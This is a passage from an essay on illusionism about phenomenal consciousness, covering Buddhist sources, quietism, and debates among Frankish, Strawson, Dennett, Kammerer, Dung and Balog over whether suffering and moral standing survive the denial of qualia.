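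The Yogācāra school, to which Vasubandhu belonged, denied that there are objects outside the mind. Garfield argues that if we reject those objects, we must also reject the inner subjectivity they supposedly appeared to, so there is no experience with a felt character of its own. He thinks that people who believe in such experience accept what Sellars called the Myth of the Given, the idea that something can be present to the mind before the mind has interpreted it.

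Chaturvedi (2023), in *Is the Mind a Magic Trick?*, raises two doubts about Garfield's use of Vasubandhu. The Vasubandhu of the fourth or fifth century probably didn't write the poem, and he is usually read as an idealist who holds that the world is "nothing but mind", which seems inconsistent with denying consciousness. Chaturvedi therefore examines works that scholars attribute to Vasubandhu with more confidence, along with commentaries by the sixth-century writer Sthiramati. Both men describe the mind as an "imagination of what is non-existent". On their account, inner speech leads the mind to pick things out, classify them and fix on them, which produces the appearance of a self with mental states. Chaturvedi considers whether their theory leaves room for anything phenomenal, such as pleasant and unpleasant feeling or the mind's "intrinsic luminosity", and concludes that both do appear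 to be strong illusionists, particularly if phenomenal states must represent something.

If Chaturvedi is right, philosophers denied phenomenal consciousness more than a thousand years before Descartes, and they weren't trying to protect a physical picture of the world, because they didn't accept one. This is good evidence that the denial doesn't depend on Descartes's idea of matter. These philosophers gave an answer, so they weren't quietists, but they came closer to quietism in their advice to people seeking liberation. They advised such a person to believe at first that only consciousness exists, which weakens her attachment to external things, and later to give up that belief too, because she may become attached to it.

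Garfield also describes a rival Buddhist school, Madhyamaka, which treats consciousness as a network of relations among objects, sense organs, sensory systems and concepts. Closer To Truth's *Buddhism’s Empty Illusory Phenomenal Consciousness* reports his view that people who accept this lose only the false belief that conscious experience contains something beyond its psychology and physiology. Schwitzgebel, in *Consciousness, Idealism, and Skepticism*, argues that Garfield's critique probably rests on a false dilemma between this view and the Myth of the Given, because there may be a real stream of experience that people introspect fallibly.

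### Describing systems physically

Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on eliminativism, proposes that people stop sorting things into conscious and unconscious and instead describe what each system is made of and what it can do. He compares a human and an insect to a racing car and a child's toy car, which differ greatly in size and ability but share some features. On this approach, nobody should answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether insects feel pain. A researcher should instead list what a given insect's nervous system does and how the insect behaves when something harms it. Tomasik treats these findings as part of what people mean by "pain", not as evidence of some further thing.

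Tomasik supports this with the philosopher Patricia Churchland's observation that qualia have unclear boundaries. Everyone agrees that a brick falling on a bare foot causes a feeling of pain. It is much less obvious whether there is a feeling of knowing which way is up, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people know the position of their limbs without any such feeling. But the unclear cases don't cast doubt on the pain from the brick. Tomasik also does not entirely drop the line between conscious and unconscious. He suggests replacing "conscious", in humans, with something like "globally available", which describes information that reaches the systems behind speech, memory and high-level thought. A reductive realist could accept this and say that Tomasik has discovered what consciousness is.

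Tomasik's reason for not saying so is practical. He thinks reductionism is a reasonable view, but that people who hold it tend to slide back into property dualism. He calls eliminativism "training wheels" for those who can't yet use the word "consciousness" without doing this. By 2015 he was leaning towards giving up the word altogether.

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, applies Wittgenstein's remarks to conversational AI systems. He argues that someone who takes in the remark about "a something about which nothing can be said" will stop thinking there is a hidden fact about whether such a system is conscious, and will reach a "post-reflective silence". How people should talk about these systems would then depend on living with them, learning how they work and holding a wide public conversation. Shanahan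 admits that the silence is fragile and that dualist inclinations easily return.

### What silence leaves unexplained

That admission supports Frankish, who agrees with much of what Mandik says but thinks quietism is a poor tactic. He recalls a sketch in which the comedian Bob Newhart plays a psychiatrist whose only advice to a neurotic patient is "Stop it!" The advice may be sound, but it doesn't help her. People easily fall into dualist thinking, and Frankish thinks anyone who wants them to stop must explain why it is so compelling.

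This is a little unfair to Wittgenstein, who did offer an explanation based on how people misread their own language. But misreadings usually go away once someone points them out. The boy presumably stopped wondering about the tailor when he learned that dresses are made of cloth. If dualist intuitions come back after people understand the diagnosis, as Shanahan and Rey both say, language is probably not their only source. Mandik can answer that most people never had these intuitions, but he still needs to explain why some philosophers do, and he doesn't.

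Realists reply more bluntly that a woman with a toothache can agree to stop using "quale", "phenomenal" and "what-it's-like", and her tooth will hurt as much as before. *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange on the website Naturalism.org, puts the point in terms of the qualities people find in experience. Frankish treats talk of such qualities as a fiction, and the realist Clark answers that they really exist, even if nobody yet understands how brain processes give rise to them. The toothache reply doesn't refute Wittgenstein or Mandik, because neither of them denies that teeth hurt, but it does show that the quietist has not said what the hurting is.

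### Does quietism escape the charge?

The charge of keeping dualist assumptions doesn't apply to a quietist. She holds no dualist belief, refuses the dualist's concept and question, and doesn't need the incompatibility premise, because she draws no conclusion from it. But her reasons for staying silent support the charge against eliminativists, because she thinks that anyone who denies qualia has to take the meaning of the word from people who believe in them. Mandik makes the same complaint about a borrowed concept when he demands that illusionists say what they are denying, although he shares their disbelief.

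Eliminativists need not concede the point for every notion of qualia. Qualia in the strong sense are defined by a list of features, so a person can understand the list and deny that anything fits it, borrowing only the description from dualists. A bare feel has no special features, and Frankish doubts that the notion has any content. He is therefore in the same position about bare feels as Mandik is about all qualia. He can consistently refuse to discuss bare feels, but he can't also claim to have shown that they don't exist, and many reductive realists say they believe in them.

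The quietist faces her own difficulty, because people can ask about pain without using any of the words she objects to. The woman with the toothache may want to know whether the hurting is anything more than what happens in her nerves and brain. If the quietist says that it isn't, and that the tooth hurts as much as the woman thinks, she is a reductive realist. If the quietist says that the woman is wrong about what her pain is like, she is moving toward illusionism. The quietist may insist that this question is confused too, but then she has to show where the confusion lies, and Díaz's participants answered a very similar question without much trouble.

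## If there are no qualia, does anyone suffer?

A woman with a toothache wants the pain to stop, not just to be explained, and she expects other people to care. In The New York Review of Books, Strawson wrote that if Dennett is right, nobody has ever really suffered, despite disease, bereavement, slavery and torture, and nobody has ever caused anyone else pain. He hoped that Dennett's view would not spread beyond universities or convince some future roboticist with great power over people's lives.

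Dennett answered Galen Strawson in The New York Review of Books that "we can handle the truth" and that people had raised this kind of alarm before. Christians feared that society would collapse if people stopped believing in an immortal soul. In the sixteenth century Philipp Melanchthon wanted some "Christian prince" to suppress Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the sun.

The comparison is a good reply to the prediction that people would behave worse if they accepted Dennett's theory. But Strawson also claimed that if the theory is true, no one is in pain. The comparison works against this claim only if a man who breaks his leg would still be in pain without qualia, as he would be without a soul, which Strawson denies. In his rejoinder, Strawson quoted Dennett's 1991 line "We're all zombies" and pointed out that a zombie feels nothing when someone shoots its arm off. Dennett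 had added a footnote calling it dishonest to quote the line out of context. Like Frankish, he thought that such a zombie would lack nothing that a person has, so he would say that its arm hurts.

### The step from qualia to suffering

Strawson's argument depends on a premise that he doesn't state:

1. Nobody's states have phenomenal properties.
2. A person suffers only if her state has a phenomenal property.
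3. So nobody suffers.

Illusionists assert only the first premise. Their critics supply the second, which an illusionist has good reason to reject. On that premise, only an inner quality makes pain matter, and everything a pain does to a person could happen without any suffering. An illusionist who accepted this would have stopped believing in the quality while still believing that only the quality matters. Someone would make a similar mistake by giving up belief in souls and concluding that nobody ever makes a decision.

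In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019), Kammerer gives the name Phenomenal Value to a milder version of the premise, which holds that some ordinary phenomenal properties make a situation good or bad in itself, or would do so if they existed. Exclusive Phenomenal Value is the stronger thesis that nothing else does this. An illusionist who accepts the stronger thesis has to conclude that nothing is good or bad in itself. One who accepts only Phenomenal Value can say that pains are bad for other reasons, but she may have to admit that they are less bad than people think. Because of the words "or would do so", an illusionist can accept either thesis without contradicting herself. However, she thinks people's idea of phenomenal pain comes from a mistake about their own minds, so she should be wary of their judgements about how bad such a pain would be.

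Kammerer, an illusionist, suspects in *Ethics without sentience* that the premise arose in ancient Greece. People first took a cool drink to be good in itself and a predator to be bad in itself. Later thinkers, from Protagoras and Democritus onwards, doubted that objects could have such values and located them in pleasures and pains instead. Philosophers after Galileo did something similar with redness, moving it into people's experience when they could find no place for it in physical objects. Kammerer offers this account of value only as a likely story. If it is right, the premise is older than Descartes, although it follows the same pattern as his account of colour.

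### Where Frankish puts the badness of pain

In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) says that illusionists deny only that experiences have "irreducibly subjective" properties, which exist only for the person having the experience and can't be captured by any account of what the experience does. They accept that people see, hear and feel pain, and that each animal has its own perspective because it is sensitive to particular things and responds to them in its own way. Similarly, Hippocrates wasn't denying that people had seizures when he said that epilepsy, the "sacred disease", did not come from the gods.

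Strawson thinks illusionists merely attach the word "consciousness" to something else. Frankish replies that the two sides can identify what they are discussing by pointing to examples. If a realist punches him on the nose, he enters a state he dislikes very much, and that state is what the two sides disagree about. He may be wrong about its nature, but he isn't denying that he is in it. Schwitzgebel used examples in the same way to defend realism, and the method works equally well for Frankish here. It also brings his view close to reductive realism.

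Frankish then has to say why pain is bad. A person in severe pain has a powerful sense that something is harming part of her body. The pain seizes her attention, disrupts her thoughts and gives her an overwhelming desire for relief. She feels helpless, restless and afraid. Frankish holds that the badness of pain lies in these reactions, which he takes to make up the experience. He still calls pain intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself and not only because of what it leads to. He thinks people in pain just say that it feels bad because they can't observe the processes behind their own judgement.

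This account won't persuade someone who finds it obvious that the reactions could occur without the feeling.

### Pain without distress, and distress without behaviour

In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung mentions that patients with pain asymbolia, who recognise their pains without minding them, may not experience pain as bad. If a nurse pricked such a patient's finger, the patient might say that it hurts and where, but not be distressed or pull her hand away.

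On Frankish's account, the patient has part of the usual pattern of reactions. She can locate and recognise the pain, but she has no fear and no desire for relief. Fear and the desire for relief are most of what makes pain bad, so her pain is hardly bad at all. She may still be in danger, because she might not protect her hand.

The case is harder for a realist who thinks that pain is a single awful quality, separate from every reaction to it. This realist has to say either that the patient is in an awful state and doesn't care, or that the awfulness disappeared along with her reactions, which then needs explaining. A realist can avoid the problem by saying that an ordinary pain involves two feelings, a sensation and its unpleasantness, and that the patient has lost the unpleasantness. A reductive realist can add that the unpleasantness disappeared with the reactions because it consists in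 them or in the brain activity behind them. So the case is evidence against the idea that the bare sensation makes pain bad, but it doesn't show that feelings are unimportant.

Kammerer describes a case of distress without behaviour, which Frankish quotes at length. Every night a man called Piotr wakes up and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. Then he falls asleep, and the episode leaves no trace in his memory or character. Most people would say that this hour is terrible, and Kammerer thinks they say so because of how it feels. He then imagines Zombie Piotr, who is in exactly the same physical and functional state every night but has no phenomenal experience. Kammerer accepts that the zombie's hour is bad too. But if Phenomenal Value is true, Piotr's hour has a source of badness that the zombie's lacks, and it would be an "amazing coincidence" if the two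 were equally bad. This is awkward for illusionists, since on their view everyone who has ever been in pain was in the zombie's position.

Frankish replies by describing how he imagines Piotr. He remembers the worst pain he has ever had, supposes that Piotr's is as bad or worse, and adds the thought that no functional description could capture it. If illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was a functional state. The two hours then differ only in the added thought, which shouldn't affect how bad they are. As he puts it, "What I find distressing about pain isn't that it poses a hard problem." He thinks the zombie's hour seems milder because people picture a few abstract desires and judgements instead of the whole enormously complicated state.

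Frankish also asks what a purely phenomenal pain would be like. To imagine one, we have to remove all of Piotr's psychological reactions as well as his outward behaviour. Piotr is then relaxed, his heart isn't racing, his attention is free, he doesn't want anything to stop, and he doesn't even believe he is in pain, yet he is supposed to be in agony. Frankish can't imagine this, and he doesn't think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the phenomenal quality.

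Frankish's argument is strong against anyone who thinks the feel of pain is separate from the reactions to it, but weaker against a realist who thinks fear and discomfort are themselves feelings. That realist will say that Frankish has removed the badness by removing the feelings, and a reductive realist expects the badness to go when the feelings do. Frankish has still shown that an illusionist can consistently think pain is as bad as everyone supposes, which is all he needs to answer Strawson.

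### Balog's warning

Balog argues that illusionism would damage people's moral outlook. She imagines Zombie-Mary, a scientist who knows all about human biology but has never felt anything. When Zombie-Mary sees a road accident, she feels no horror or sadness. Balog thinks Zombie-Mary understands neither pain nor why it is bad, because people grasp moral concepts through their own experience of suffering and flourishing. If illusionists are right, everyone is like Zombie-Mary. People who came to believe this would start to see one another as most people see robots, and would care less.

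Frankish replies that illusionists don't want people to stop talking about what their experiences are like. He thinks such talk tracks something very important, namely what things mean to a person, as her reactions to them show. Similarly, a laptop user can learn that the icons on the screen don't depict the machine's insides and still keep using them.

The thought experiment also shows less than Balog wants. Zombie-Mary is supposed to be a physical duplicate of an ordinary scientist, so she turns pale at the accident, runs to help and lies awake afterwards. She seems cold because Balog describes her as having no gut reaction, but illusionists don't think people lack gut reactions. Balog would say that these reactions are not real feelings and that explaining value by dispositions changes the concept of value, but illusionists reject that premise.

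Balog also cites a study in which people were more reluctant to harm a creature the more capable of experience they thought it was. She infers that illusionists might have less empathy. The study would support this if illusionists thought other people had no experiences, but Frankish thinks they do, so he has as much reason as anyone to avoid hurting them. A reader who misunderstood illusionism might still become callous, and Balog's worry about its spread in popular culture is more reasonable if it is about such readers. She doesn't treat the danger as evidence that illusionism is false. She says that if illusionism were true, people would have to accept the moral loss.

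### What follows for animals

Frankish thinks illusionism makes it easier to decide how to treat animals. If what matters is an irreducibly subjective quality, nobody can check whether a lizard has it, and theories about which things have it range from humans alone to every particle. Natural selection couldn't have tuned people's sympathies to the quality either, because selection can respond only to physical differences. A realist about this quality also has to draw a sharp line between creatures with an inner life and creatures without one, even though evolution and growth rarely produce sharp lines.

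Frankish proposes that scientists study in detail what an animal is sensitive to and how it responds, then place the animal in a "consciousness space" with many dimensions. People would then stop asking whether to care about a creature and ask, "How should we care about this creature?" In his view, an animal's pain is bad because of how the animal reacts to the injury, even if it has no illusion of having qualia. An animal that can also reflect on its pain may suffer more by worrying or find some comfort, but the pain would be bad without reflection. Frankish mentions AI systems only in passing, along with insects and aliens, as beings whose consciousness people have no idea how to judge. He admits that research won't settle how much weight to give an animal's suffering against a human's.

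These are advantages over dualism, but a reductive realist can claim most of them too. If feelings are physical or functional states, she can study them in the same way and accept that they come in degrees. Frankish notes that some realists have already proposed detailed profiles of animal consciousness.

### Kammerer's ethics without sentience

Kammerer thinks illusionists and reductive realists should both accept a larger change. Many philosophers think sentience, the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, separates creatures that matter in a special way from those that don't. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that sentience probably can't play this role if the mind is material. If phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, it gives nobody moral standing. If it exists and is physical, it is very different from how it seems, and he sees two problems with giving it this role.

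One problem with basing our treatment of animals on consciousness is that there may be no fact about which animals are conscious. Suppose human consciousness turns out to be the broadcasting of information across the brain. A rabbit's brain does something similar but not identical. Nothing settles how similar it must be to count, so people would have to decide how to use the word "conscious". Kammerer thinks that how we ought to treat a rabbit can't depend on a choice about a word. The same would go for machines.

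The other problem is that eliminativism would weaken people's reasons for thinking that consciousness matters. It seems beyond doubt that pain is bad, because anyone can attend to a pain and apparently see that it is. But if introspection misleads people about what pain is, they should also trust it less about value. Their belief that pain is bad would be no better founded than other moral impressions, some of which have been badly wrong, like the ancient Greeks' acceptance of slavery.

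Kammerer suggests that, even without qualia, an animal's pain may be bad because the animal wants it to stop. Scientists can define a desire by what it does and study it from outside, and desires range from the simplest attraction or avoidance to a person's care for her children. Kammerer's suggestion is close to Frankish's account, which includes the desire for relief. But Frankish thinks people can keep their view of how bad pain is, whereas Kammerer thinks they have lost one of their main reasons for it.

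Dung's best reply is that introspection can be wrong about some things and right about others. A person may wrongly think that her pain is non-physical and still know that she is in pain. Dung says that the judgement that pain is bad is neutral about whether pain is physical, since it amounts to "Whatever this is, this is really bad." Finding out that her pain is physical therefore gives her no reason to withdraw the judgement. Dung also thinks that unclear cases are a problem for everyone. If moral standing depends on desires or on reason, some creatures will be borderline cases there too. Ethics has such cases anyway. Someone may have a duty to give ten dollars a month to charity but not a million, although no single cent marks where the duty ends.

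Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, answers that Dung has defended only the claim that consciousness sometimes matters. The usual, stronger view is that a conscious pain matters far more than an otherwise similar unconscious state. He adds that people found the badness of pain uniquely certain because they thought they knew their pains immediately, and that if they don't, they lose the reason for that special certainty. Similarly, an error in the Bible is a bigger problem for a reader who thinks it infallible than for one who thinks it contains some history.

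Kammerer is right that someone who attends to her toothache learns nothing about how bad a similar state would be if it weren't conscious, because she has never been able to compare the two. But Dung's neutral judgement is enough to answer Strawson. An illusionist can make that judgement about her own toothache as sincerely as a dualist can, and a dentist doesn't need to think the judgement infallible before giving her an injection.
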